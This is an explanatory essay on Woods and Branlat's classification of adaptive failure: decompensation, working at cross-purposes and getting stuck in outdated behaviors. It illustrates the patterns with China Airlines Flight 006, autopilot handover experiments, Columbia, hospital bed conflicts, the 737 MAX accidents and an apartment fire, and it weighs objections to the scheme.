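# Woods and Branlat's three patterns of adaptive failure: decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck in outdated behaviors

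## What Woods and Branlat set out to explain

Woods and Branlat's three patterns of adaptive failure are a classification of how people, organizations and machines break down while trying to cope with trouble. David Woods is an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and machines work together. He and Matthieu Branlat published the classification in 2011 in a chapter of *Resilience Engineering in Practice*. The classification belongs to resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that studies how systems cope with surprise and how organizations can build and manage the ability to do so.

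In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe three patterns. In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to adapt while disturbances keep piling up. In working at cross-purposes, people in different roles each do what makes sense locally, but the combined result harms the whole. A system gets stuck in outdated behaviors when it relies too heavily on methods that worked in the past. Woods and Branlat illustrate the patterns with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. In their view, organizations must either anticipate and avoid these patterns or recognize when they are in one and get out.

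### The parts of an adaptive system

An adaptive system is a person, team, organization or human-machine combination that changes how it works in response to events. One example is a family in an old house with a gas boiler. The thermostat fires the boiler whenever the living room cools below the setting. Together they are the base controller, the part of a system that directly counteracts disturbances. A base controller can also be a person, such as whoever fed the stove before there were thermostats. The supervisor is the person or role that watches the base controller and can redirect it or take over. In this house, the supervisor is a parent who notices that the boiler has been running since lunch and looks for an open window.

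The thermostat responds only to the temperature of the room, but the parent can also find out how hard the boiler is working to hold that temperature. A room can stay at twenty degrees all afternoon while the boiler runs closer and closer to its limit, which is how decompensation begins.

Adaptive capacity is harder to see. Woods (2018) defines it as the potential to adjust patterns of activity to handle future changes, and stresses that this potential exists before any disruption requires it. The family's adaptive capacity might consist of a wood stove in the back room, an electric heater in a cupboard and a parent who knows how to drain the pipes. In a mild winter the family needs none of these, and someone looking for ways to save money would see only an unused stove. A family with plenty of adaptive capacity may go years without changing its routine, because Woods means being ready to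 modify plans when they stop fitting rather than constantly changing them.

Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past the range it can handle. A house's boiler needs electricity for its pump and controls, so if a storm cuts the power for three days, a house with no backup goes abruptly from comfortable to burst pipes. A family that lights the stove, moves everyone into the back room and drains the pipes is miserable for three days but keeps the house intact. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its limits.

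Woods argues that the limits of a system's normal range move, and that the people responsible for the system tend to be overconfident about where they are. He says this error persists partly because people throughout an organization anticipate bottlenecks and quietly fill gaps, so the system performs better than its design alone would allow. Managers who see only the good performance may then cut the resources that produced it, such as the unlit stove.

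### Fitting some conditions better means fitting others worse

Woods and Branlat start from a trade-off: as a system comes to fit some conditions better, it comes to fit others worse. Suppose a family removes its wood stove, blocks the chimney and buys a more efficient boiler. Heating bills fall, the back room gains floor space, and ordinary winters are easier. The house is still poorly suited to a heat wave, because the family has never needed to cool it and has no way to do so. The change has also made the house less suited to a winter power cut, because it no longer has a stove that works without electricity.

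Woods and Branlat claim that every adaptive system is well-adapted, under-adapted and maladapted at once. Money, space and attention are finite, so what a system uses to prepare for one set of conditions is not available for another. Conditions also vary and keep changing. At any moment, the system fits some conditions, is unprepared for others, and is hindered by its preparations in still others. Further improvement shifts these mismatches but does not eliminate them.

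Researchers in other fields have made similar observations. Woods (2019) quotes the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who define "robust yet fragile" systems as those that withstand the disturbances they were designed for but break under unexpected ones. Woods (2013), in *How Human Adaptive Systems Balance Fundamental Trade-offs*, goes further and describes several trade-offs as hard limits on any adaptive system, five of which bound the performance of all human ones. He also reports that complexity theorists are still looking for a formalization that would derive the many observed trade-offs from one or a few basic ones. The principle is therefore a broad generalization with a good deal of support, but not a theorem.

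The claim that all systems are partly maladapted is also not very informative on its own. It is hard to refute, because for any system a critic can imagine some condition that it would handle badly. The claim becomes useful once somebody can say which conditions a particular system fits badly, how near those conditions are, and how to recognize that the system is approaching them.

The trade-off changes where an investigator looks for the causes of failure. The 2006 book *Resilience Engineering*, edited by Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson, treats failure as the result of the adaptations people need to cope with a complex world, rather than as a malfunction. Time and resources are finite, so every adjustment is approximate, and an approximation that works on most days will sooner or later fail. An investigator who accepts this spends less effort looking for the broken part or the careless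 operator and more on working out what the system had become good at.

### Whether anyone can manage it

According to Woods and Branlat, "pessimists" such as the sociologist Charles Perrow see adaptive systems as trapped in cycles that end in collapse, because every system is badly fitted to something and the world keeps changing. Resilience engineers are more optimistic. They think people can monitor a system's adaptive capacity, notice when it is running low and do something about it.

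Perrow's own argument is narrower than the label suggests, since it concerns a certain kind of technology rather than adaptive systems in general. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, set out its two central ideas. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest. In a system with both, small independent failures combine in unforeseen ways and spread before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, holds that a major accident in such a system becomes more likely over time, whatever people do to increase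 safety.

Safety measures are part of the problem, because adding a backup device makes the system more complex and may encourage people to take more risks. Dulac and colleagues recount one of the examples behind this argument. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) granted that governments and companies can always do more through regulation, design and training, but still maintained that some complex systems "are just too dangerous to exist".

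Resilience engineers accept much of this. Bergström and Dekker (2014), in *Bridging the Macro and the Micro by Considering the Meso*, credit Perrow with showing safety researchers the link between complexity and physical danger on which resilience engineering rests. Woods likewise holds that every system, however successful, has limits and will meet events beyond them. Perrow and Woods disagree about what people can do as such an event approaches. Perrow holds that operators cannot understand the trouble in time, while Woods holds that they can, at least in organizations that look ahead for bottlenecks, learn how the threats are changing before a crisis comes, and keep some readiness in reserve.

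Woods's examples include emergency rooms, which change how they work as patient loads shift, in the extreme case after a mass casualty event. He also cites the engineering teams behind large digital services. Against conventional wisdom, these teams welcome small failures even during important periods of operation, because each one helps them learn where the limits lie, and they hold extensive blameless reviews shortly afterwards. These cases show that some people manage their adaptive capacity some of the time. They are weaker evidence against Perrow, whose argument is about systems such as reactors. A reactor cannot tolerate the frequent small failures that a web service can, and an emergency room with half an hour's warning of incoming casualties has more time than a control room may get.

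Dulac and colleagues made a similar complaint about an earlier group of optimists, the researchers on "high reliability organizations", who had pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues replied that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Its record is therefore weak evidence about systems that lack such slack. But Dulac and colleagues also found Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he had considered was redundancy. Designers have others, such as removing a hazard altogether or simplifying the system. Protection doesn't always depend on foresight either, since a ship can carry lifeboats without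 anyone having predicted what will sink it. These are design measures, whereas resilience engineering relies more on what people do once the system is running, so it has to show that they can tell when trouble is building.

A list of failure patterns is meant to help managers intervene, though a thorough pessimist would think it could only describe the decline. To intervene, managers need to know what to watch, and adaptive capacity is hard to observe because it is a potential. The family cannot measure in advance whether the heater in the cupboard would be enough. It finds out on the coldest night of the year or learns from what happened to the neighbors. Past failures show where the limits of other systems lay and how those systems behaved as they approached them.

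Each pattern also requires watching for something different. To catch decompensation, a supervisor has to track how much capacity to respond is left, which good results so far don't reveal. Groups are working at cross-purposes when one group's solutions make another group's work harder, which nobody can see from inside a single group. The sign of outdated behavior is accumulating evidence that the usual methods no longer give the usual results. Woods pairs each pattern with a skill that offsets it: anticipation for decompensation, synchronizing across roles and levels for cross-purposes, and what he calls proactive learning for outdated behavior. Proactive learning means revising one's model of the situation before a collapse forces the change.

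### Where the list came from

According to Ohio State University's *Woods, David*, resilience engineering began in 2000–2003, when Woods was responding to several accidents at NASA. In the 2006 book that followed, Woods and the physician Richard Cook described decompensation as a two-phase process. Branlat and Woods then wrote a symposium paper on how systems manage their adaptive capacity. It appears in *Complex Adaptive Systems* (2010), the proceedings of a meeting held by AAAI, an association of artificial intelligence researchers. The 2011 chapter grouped decompensation with the other two patterns and presented all three as basic.

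The term "graceful extensibility" came later. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) used it for one of four meanings of resilience, another being the more familiar rebounding from trauma. In 2016, in a guide to resilience for the International Risk Governance Center in Lausanne, he restated the three patterns as the three ways graceful extensibility breaks down. The wording hardly changed ("behaviors" became "approaches"), but the claim became stronger. Woods now treated three kinds of failure that people had noticed in the field as failures of a single capacity. He also wrote that there are three ways for this capacity to fail, which implies that there is no fourth. He gave no derivation to rule out a fourth, so three is best read as the number he and his colleagues had found so far.

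Woods and Branlat drew their findings from case studies, which Woods says are the key evidence about resilient and brittle systems. In some cases, people stretched to make up for growing brittleness, while in others the ability to stretch had worn away and the system failed. He cites work on intensive care units, emergency departments and battlefields. Including successes is a strength, because a researcher who reads only accident reports cannot tell whether the same warning signs were present when nothing went wrong.

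Still, researchers chose these cases because they were instructive, not as a sample, and Woods and Branlat generalized from them. The cases can show that a pattern occurs, and in settings as different as a hospital and a battlefield. But a manager can't learn from them how often decompensation happens, what share of failures the three patterns cover together, or how many organizations showed the signs and came to no harm. Dulac and colleagues insist that the proper way to compare organizations for safety is to calculate accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation, and case studies don't supply such rates.

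Bergström and Dekker found a further gap between theory and practice across the field. Resilience engineers describe resilience as a property of a whole organization that emerges from interactions among its members, but when they collect data, they often study what individual operators do and what skills they have. This gap matters most for working at cross-purposes, where every individual may be doing a good job and the failure comes from how their work fits together.

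## Decompensation: how compensation hides a growing problem

Decompensation has two phases. In the first, the base controller offsets a growing disturbance and the output stays normal, as the room stayed at twenty degrees while the boiler neared its limit. The second phase begins at saturation, when current demands have used up all of a system's capacity to respond. The controller can no longer offset further growth in the disturbance, and the output collapses. The collapse looks sudden to a supervisor who watches only the output, even if the disturbance has been growing for hours.

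The term "decompensation" comes from medicine. When a heart weakens and pumps less blood with each beat, the body compensates. The heart beats faster, the blood vessels tighten, and the kidneys retain salt and water. These changes keep blood pressure close to normal, and the patient may feel well for a long time. But the extra fluid and tighter vessels also make the heart work harder, and eventually it can't keep up. Fluid backs up into the lungs, and a patient who seemed stable suddenly struggles to breathe. Doctors call this acute decompensated heart failure.

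In Woods and Branlat's aviation examples, ice builds up on a wing or an engine slowly loses power, and the aircraft begins to pull to one side. The autopilot corrects a little more each minute, so the aircraft keeps flying straight and the crew has no obvious reason to investigate. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already rolling. This is a bumpy transfer, a sudden handover of control that itself disturbs the process being controlled. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, blame such transfers on a common division of labor, in which the automation handles every disturbance and a person steps in only when the automation no longer can. They cite, among other sources, the official report on a commuter aircraft that crashed in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994.

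### Why an alarm on the output comes late

Suppose a controller can cancel a disturbance unit for unit, up to 20 units. The disturbance starts at zero and grows by 2 units a minute, so the controller saturates at minute 10. A supervisor can deal with the cause but needs 4 minutes to understand the situation and act.

An alarm set to sound when 2 units of disturbance go uncorrected will sound at minute 11. Help comes at minute 15, when the disturbance has reached 30 units and 10 of them are uncorrected. Making the alarm more sensitive barely helps, because the output shows no sign of trouble before minute 10. If the alarm sounded then, at the first trace of error, help would come at minute 14 with 8 units uncorrected.

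Now suppose the alert sounds when the controller is using half its capacity. It sounds at minute 5. When help comes at minute 9, the output is still normal and the controller has 2 units left.

Those 2 units are the system's capacity for maneuver, which is how much more it can respond before saturation. A fire commander who holds a crew in reserve is protecting the same capacity. Help can come in time only if the capacity for maneuver at the alert is at least the growth rate multiplied by the time the supervisor needs. Here that is 2 × 4 = 8 units, so an alert at half capacity, which leaves 10, is early enough.

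If the disturbance grew by 4 units a minute instead, the supervisor would need 16 units of spare capacity. The alert at half capacity would sound at minute 2.5, the controller would saturate at minute 5, and help would arrive at minute 6.5, with 6 units uncorrected. A supervisor therefore needs to know both how much capacity remains and how fast it is shrinking.

### China Airlines Flight 006

China Airlines Flight 006 went through both phases in less than four minutes. The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs them from the flight recorder.

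On February 19, 1985, the Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco, with 274 people on board. The outer engine on the right wing stopped responding to the throttle, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out. With only the other three engines producing thrust, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. The autopilot did not control the rudder, so it could counter this only with the ailerons and spoilers, the wing panels that control roll. It turned the control wheel to the left, but could turn it no further than about 23 degrees.

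| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 knots |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left | 243 knots |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left | falling |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level | falling |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 knots |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | 221 knots |

Between 10:12:30 and 10:13:43 the wheel went from 7 degrees to its limit while the bank changed by about one degree. Fifteen seconds later the wings passed through level, and the aircraft kept rolling to the right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, which left him flying an aircraft banked at 64 degrees. It entered cloud, and both pilots became disoriented. The captain regained control only when he could see the horizon again, and leveled off at about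 9,500 feet. Forces of around five times gravity had torn away parts of the tail and two people were seriously hurt, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

As in a failing heart, the compensation made the underlying problem worse. Holding the wings level without the rudder made the aircraft slip sideways, which added drag and slowed it. As it slowed, the autopilot had to turn the wheel further and further to keep it level. Boeing's training manual instead prescribed adding thrust, trimming the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered, and then disengaging the autopilot. Centering the wheel would also have restored most of the autopilot's capacity for maneuver.

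The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Until about 10:14 the heading had changed by only 4 degrees, and the airspeed and the turning wheel were the only signs in the cockpit that the problem was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and he did not regularly scan it. The NTSB still gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It noted that the same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, both of which reached their destinations without further incident.

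The accident fits the pattern closely for roll, where the problem was hidden, but less well for airspeed, which fell visibly. The falling airspeed drew the captain's attention away from the roll problem.

### Measuring the capacity that remains

Eraslan and colleagues, who are control engineers, turned capacity for maneuver into a number. For each actuator, the device that moves a control surface, they compute

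c = 1 − |u| / u_max

where u is the control input and u_max is the largest input the actuator can deliver. The value is 1 when the actuator is idle and 0 when it saturates. If there are several actuators, they use the lowest value. Applied to the wheel on Flight 006, the formula gives about 0.69 at 10:12:30, 0.13 at 10:13:10 and 0 at 10:13:43. A gauge showing c would have been close to empty half a minute before saturation, while the bank still looked normal.

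Eraslan and colleagues based their alert on how fast remaining capacity changes, rather than on a fixed level of c. They modeled a pilot who notices when the smoothed rate of change differs from its average in normal flight by at least three standard deviations. They then tested the timing of this alert on people.

Each subject sat at a laptop with a joystick while an autopilot kept a sphere, representing the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. Partway through, the simulated aircraft suddenly became slow to respond. A sound signaled the subject to take over when the fault occurred, when the pilot model would have detected it, or several seconds later. Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, faced a harsh fault, and three faced a mild one. Eraslan and colleagues measured the handover disturbance as the typical tracking error in the ten seconds after the fault minus that in the ten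 seconds before it.

| Fault and alert | Alert after fault | Takeover after fault | Handover disturbance | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, immediate | 0 s | 0.98 s | 82 | 354 |
| Harsh, by remaining capacity | 1.1 s | 2.12 s | 26 | 348 |
| Harsh, late | 5.5 s | 6.64 s | 216 | 383 |
| Mild, immediate | 0 s | 1.02 s | 209 | 236 |
| Mild, by remaining capacity | 6.2 s | 7.20 s | 203 | 217 |
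| Mild, late | 10 s | 11.06 s | 196 | 259 |

With the harsh fault, the alert timed by remaining capacity gave by far the smoothest handover. Over the whole flight, though, its tracking error did not differ significantly from the immediate alert's. Both did much better than the autopilot alone, which scored 478. With the mild fault, its handover was no longer smoother, and three subjects are too few to say much about the small differences that remain.

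The handover measure is also flawed because it starts at the fault rather than at the takeover, so with a late alert it mostly records how badly the autopilot flew beforehand. In the mild, late condition, subjects took control 11 seconds after the fault, when the ten-second window had already closed, so the score of 196 measures only the autopilot's flying. The harsh result for late alerts has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the autopilot was flying for more than six of the ten seconds. The comparison between 82 and 26 is cleaner, because the subject was flying for most of the window in both conditions, but it is unclear why waiting one second should help so much.

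The subjects in this experiment were also responding to a sound and had no gauge to read. The results concern when to call a person, and are weak evidence about whether people would notice shrinking capacity on their own. The fault was sudden, so there was no long first phase in which compensation could hide it.

A gauge of remaining capacity could mislead a supervisor. With the harsh fault, the failing autopilot kept more spare capacity than any human pilot, scoring 8.92 on the researchers' scale, while the highest human score was 7.06. It had this capacity left because it was using its actuators badly, which also made its tracking the worst. High remaining capacity can mean that a controller has little to do or that it isn't doing enough, so a supervisor also needs to see the output to tell which.

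In the second design, an adaptive autopilot flies the aircraft throughout, and the supervisor uses a lever to set how far it holds back from its limits. A higher setting preserves more capacity, but the aircraft follows its commands less closely. Ten subjects from the first experiment supervised a simulated F-16 through two faults, which cut the effectiveness of its controls to 20 percent and then to 15 percent. After the faults, the supervised autopilot followed its course more closely than any of three autopilots flying alone. It also kept more capacity in reserve, scoring 1.16 against 0.81 to 0.92 for the others. Its tracking improved further when it received an estimate of each fault's severity.

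These subjects saw a running trace of remaining capacity. But a sound and a colored line also alerted them to every fault and its severity, which the computer estimated, and the researchers had taught them good settings for each severity. The experiment shows that a trained person can help an autopilot manage its reserves, but not how much the trace contributed, because every subject had it.

### Missing information or misplaced trust

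Researchers disagree about why supervisors take over late. One explanation is that supervisors aren't told how much the automation is compensating. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued this in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), using Flight 006 as an example. He imagined a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the engine lost power, the first officer would probably say "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the cause. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting that they were growing. In his account of decompensation, Woods also emphasizes seeing how much effort the base controller is making.

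Norman also describes a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA in 1987. The autopilot had been turning the control wheel to offset the growing imbalance between the wings, and neither pilot had noticed. Then the second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading that he didn't understand, which led the captain to investigate. The captain sent him to look at the wing, glanced around the cockpit and saw that the wheel was cocked to the right. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

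But people don't always speak up. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer hadn't noticed, because the captain rarely answered him anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman concludes that the problem is missing feedback, with or without automation. These cases slightly weaken his thought experiment, since a human first officer might also have said nothing.

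Norman concedes that the information about effort was technically available on both Flight 006 and the leaking aircraft, because the wheel turned in front of the crew, but he complains that nothing drew attention to it. While writing the paper, he took part in an informal re-creation of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the simulator also missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

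The rival explanation gives a larger role to the supervisor's attention and trust. In this research, complacency means monitoring automation too little because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on what the automation indicates, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

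The captain of Flight 006 was in that position, with an engine to restart and airspeed to recover. Missing information can explain why he did not act before 10:13:58, but not the next 52 seconds, when the output itself was going wrong. During that time the attitude indicator, right beside the airspeed indicator he was watching, showed the growing bank.

In other accidents, no effort by the automation was hidden from the crew. In 1982, a DC-10 overran the runway at Boston after its automatic throttle had kept it well above the approach speed the crew had selected. The airspeed was displayed in the cockpit, and the NTSB listed the captain's "decision to accept and maintain an excessive airspeed" among the causes.

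*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the automation without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the automation anyway. Flight 006 looks like a case of the weak form, and the Boston overrun looks like a case of the strong form. A more prominent display might help with the weak form, but would do little for someone who has already seen the evidence and set it aside. The paper instead proposes tools that add "epistemic friction", features that prompt people to question the system's output before they accept it.

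Pilots can also misread the position of the wheel, the cue that the captain of Flight 006 missed. In January 2021 a Boeing 737 operated by the Indonesian airline Sriwijaya Air crashed into the Java Sea. *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*, published by AviationPros, reports that Indonesian investigators blamed the pilots' over-reliance on automation and their belief that the aircraft was steering right as commanded. It was rolling left, although the wheel was turned to the right. Indonesia's final report, as excerpted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, suggests that the pilots were not watching the attitude display closely enough. They may have taken the wheel's position to mean that the aircraft was rolling too far right, and so corrected in the wrong direction.

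Accident reports can't easily show whether crews take over late mainly because they lack information or mainly because they aren't paying attention, since the crew would be late either way. An experiment with a slowly growing fault and no alarm could do better. Half the subjects would have a prominent display of the automation's effort, and half of each group would also have a second task to keep them busy. If missing information is the main problem, even busy subjects should take over earlier with the display, and subjects without it should be late even when they have nothing else to do. If inattention is the main problem, subjects with no second task should catch the fault even without the display, and busy subjects should miss it even with the display.

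Over-trust would need a further test, in which researchers track where subjects look and occasionally stop the simulation to ask how hard the automation is working. Subjects who answer correctly but still wait too long have the information and are paying attention. If they wait longer after many hours of faultless automation than after a few early failures, trust is the likely reason.

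## Working at cross-purposes and getting stuck in outdated behaviors

Decompensation happens when a system runs out of capacity. In the other two patterns, a system can fail while it still has plenty of capacity, because its parts undermine one another or it keeps using methods that no longer work.

### Safety as a shared fishery

Woods and Branlat take the tragedy of the commons as their model for cross-purposes. Suppose ten boats share a fishery. An extra day at sea earns a boat $1,000 but costs the fishery $3,000 in future catches, spread evenly over the ten boats. A skipper who goes out bears $300 of that cost and gains $700 overall. If all ten go out, each earns $1,000 and loses $3,000. Going out is still each skipper's better choice, because one who stayed home alone would be $700 worse off.

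Woods and Branlat extend the model to safety margins. A safety margin is the gap between how an organization operates and the point where it would have an accident. It is a shared resource, like a fish stock, because it protects everyone in the organization. A manager who accepts a little more risk to meet a deadline gets the credit for meeting it, but the whole organization bears the risk.

Their example is the space shuttle Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights without disaster, and NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule for building the International Space Station. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as damage to be repaired between flights. Each decision to keep flying protected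 the schedule but used up some of the shared margin.

The analogy is imperfect because NASA's managers, unlike skippers who can see their catches shrinking, had no direct measure of the margin they were using up. They also worked for one organization, whose leaders could have ordered them to stop, while competing skippers may have no common superior. Even fishing communities often do better than the model predicts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied how people who share a resource can agree on rules that preserve it, and Woods cites this work as evidence that groups can overcome cross-purposes.

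### Conflicts within a level and between levels

Some of these conflicts arise between units at the same level of an organization. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues describe several in hospitals. One intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had finished laboratory tests or intensive treatments. This preserved the unit's spare capacity but left the emergency department caring for critically ill patients, who tend to do worse when their transfer is delayed. Another emergency department, facing similar delays, moved admitted patients into the hallways of other wards without asking. Some units also reserved beds they didn't yet need.

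Stephens and colleagues call these strategies defensive because a unit protects its own capacity for maneuver by restricting other units or borrowing from them. The hospital's total spare capacity stays the same at best, and at worst it shrinks because each unit puts effort into pushing work onto the next.

Other conflicts arise between levels of an organization, and can start at the top or lower down. A hospital policy requiring one nurse for every intensive care patient made it harder for the unit to cope and may have led it to turn patients away. In the Columbia case, line managers' decisions eroded a margin that the whole agency wanted to keep. Senior managers can watch for such erosion, but Stephens and colleagues warn that closer monitoring may encourage units to game whatever is being measured.

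Units at the same level can sometimes settle a conflict themselves. One emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas to house admitted patients, and the inpatient services agreed to supply the nurses. The emergency department freed some of its staff, and the wards avoided a shortage of beds. But two units can't change a staffing rule that neither controls, so when the conflict is between levels, someone higher up usually has to change the rule.

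### How systems get stuck

A system can get stuck by failing to revise its assessment of what is happening. In the old house with the gas boiler, a parent might decide that an open window is cooling the living room and keep checking the windows after finding them all shut. A system can also understand the situation but fail to revise its plan. The parent might know the boiler has broken but keep waiting for the repairman after snow has closed the road.

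Organizations can also explain away contrary evidence, and Woods again uses Columbia as an example. The indicators showed that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits, but NASA discounted them under production pressure. Every safe landing after a foam strike seemed to confirm that foam was harmless, although it showed only that foam had not yet hit a vital spot hard enough.

Literal-minded automation cannot check whether its model of the world matches the actual world. If a family lights a wood stove beside the thermostat, the thermostat registers a warm room and shuts off the boiler while the pipes upstairs freeze. The thermostat is working as designed, but its designer assumed that the air around it would be typical of the house.

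### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX had literal-minded automation with far more power to do harm. Its MCAS software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When that angle became too large, the software was designed to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) analyze the two crashes that followed, which killed 346 people. They call automation "strong" when it has the authority to act on its own and "silent" when its supervisors can't easily see what it is doing. Strong, silent automation is most dangerous when its model of the world is also wrong.

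The first crash was Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on October 29, 2018. According to the official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the plane's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the flight recorder shows the mismatch with the right sensor during the takeoff roll. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up. MCAS activated 17 times in one stretch of just over four minutes. One activation lowered the trim setting by about 1.5 units in 6 seconds, and the captain needed 8 seconds to restore it.

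MCAS did not decompensate. An autopilot that decompensates responds correctly to a real disturbance until it reaches its limit. MCAS was wrong to activate even the first time, because the aircraft was not close to a stall. It was also far from its limit, since it could start again five seconds after each activation ended. A gauge of its remaining capacity would not have warned the crew, and more capacity would have made the aircraft harder to save.

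The pilots' side of the accident looks more like decompensation. The captain's corrections kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet while the first officer read a checklist. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer did not trim enough. This was a bumpy transfer of control, but the captain had not reached a physical limit. KNKT could not determine why he didn't mention the trimming, though it considered heavy workload one possible explanation.

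In the second accident, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the pilots did reach a limit. The procedure issued after the first crash required pilots to turn a trim wheel by hand, but at the aircraft's speed the air pressed on the tail too hard for the wheel to work. Their only remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. An analyst can therefore find exhausted capacity or literal-minded automation in the same accident, depending on whether he or she examines the pilots or the software.

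Boeing's repair dealt with the faulty model and the excessive authority. Boeing (2019) announced that the redesigned MCAS would compare both sensors and activate only if they agreed. It would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to override it with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training, which had not mentioned MCAS before the first crash. The comparison detects disagreement between the sensors, but it would miss a failure that affected both in the same way.

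MCAS fits "outdated behaviors" somewhat loosely. Conditions on the Lion Air aircraft had changed, because an engineer had installed the faulty sensor only the day before the crash. But this was not a case of discounting evidence of the change, because the designers had given MCAS no way to use the good sensor on the other side of the nose. Boeing fits the pattern better. Dekker and Woods recount that in 2015 a company reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design anyway. They also describe a wider habit of treating each such accident as an isolated design fault with its own technical fix, which keeps engineers from treating misbehaving automation as a general risk.

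### An apartment fire that fits all three patterns

Woods and Branlat illustrate their classification with a fire on the first floor of an apartment building. In the fire service they describe, engine companies bring the water, and ladder companies force doors and search for victims. One ladder company opened up the burning apartment, as its routine required, while another went to the floor above to search. The engine companies could not position their trucks well on the busy street, so no water reached the fire, which kept growing.

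The commander sent an "all hands" signal to tell dispatchers that every company at the scene was working and more were needed. At almost the same moment, the crew upstairs radioed that they were in trouble, and the commander had nobody free to send. Within a minute, an explosion filled the stairwell with flames. The crew had not managed to get into the upstairs apartment, so they had no refuge and no way out.

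The evidence for decompensation is that no crew was free. An "all hands" signal is an alert about remaining capacity, but this one came when none remained, and new companies needed time to arrive. Commanders guard against this by keeping some crews uncommitted, as tactical reserves, to respond to a sudden change. The drawback is that a crew waiting in the street could be searching for someone inside.

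The open door is evidence of working at cross-purposes. It gave the first ladder company access to the apartment, but it also let air reach the fire and put the crew upstairs in greater danger. The door is also evidence of outdated behavior. Opening it early makes sense if a hose crew is right behind, but the company kept to the routine when that was no longer the case.

Decompensation fits this fire least well. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot masked the growing problem, whereas the people outside this fire could see it getting worse. The case fits only Woods and Branlat's broader definition, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as challenges cascade. That definition covers almost any emergency that overwhelms its responders.

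The three failures are also connected, since one missing hose line accounts for much of what went wrong. If the ladder company had kept the door shut until water arrived, the fire would have had less air, the crew upstairs would probably have had more time, and the commander might not have needed a spare crew so soon.

### Objections to the classification

If all three labels apply to one incident, critics can reasonably ask what the labels distinguish. Columbia raises the same question because it is used as an example of both an eroded commons and discounted evidence. A classification is most informative when its categories do not overlap, or at least when an analyst can say what would count against applying each one.

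Whether a behavior is "maladaptive" also depends on whose goals and what time span the analyst chooses. *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety* (Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson, 2015) reviews a paper on fishing skippers who work in dangerous seas. According to that paper, the safest response would be to stop fishing in borderline conditions, while the resilient response was to carry on and develop the skills to survive. Carrying on is adaptive for this season's income but may be maladaptive over a working life. In one hospital study, patients moved into ward hallways did no worse, although the move looks like a hostile act by the emergency department.

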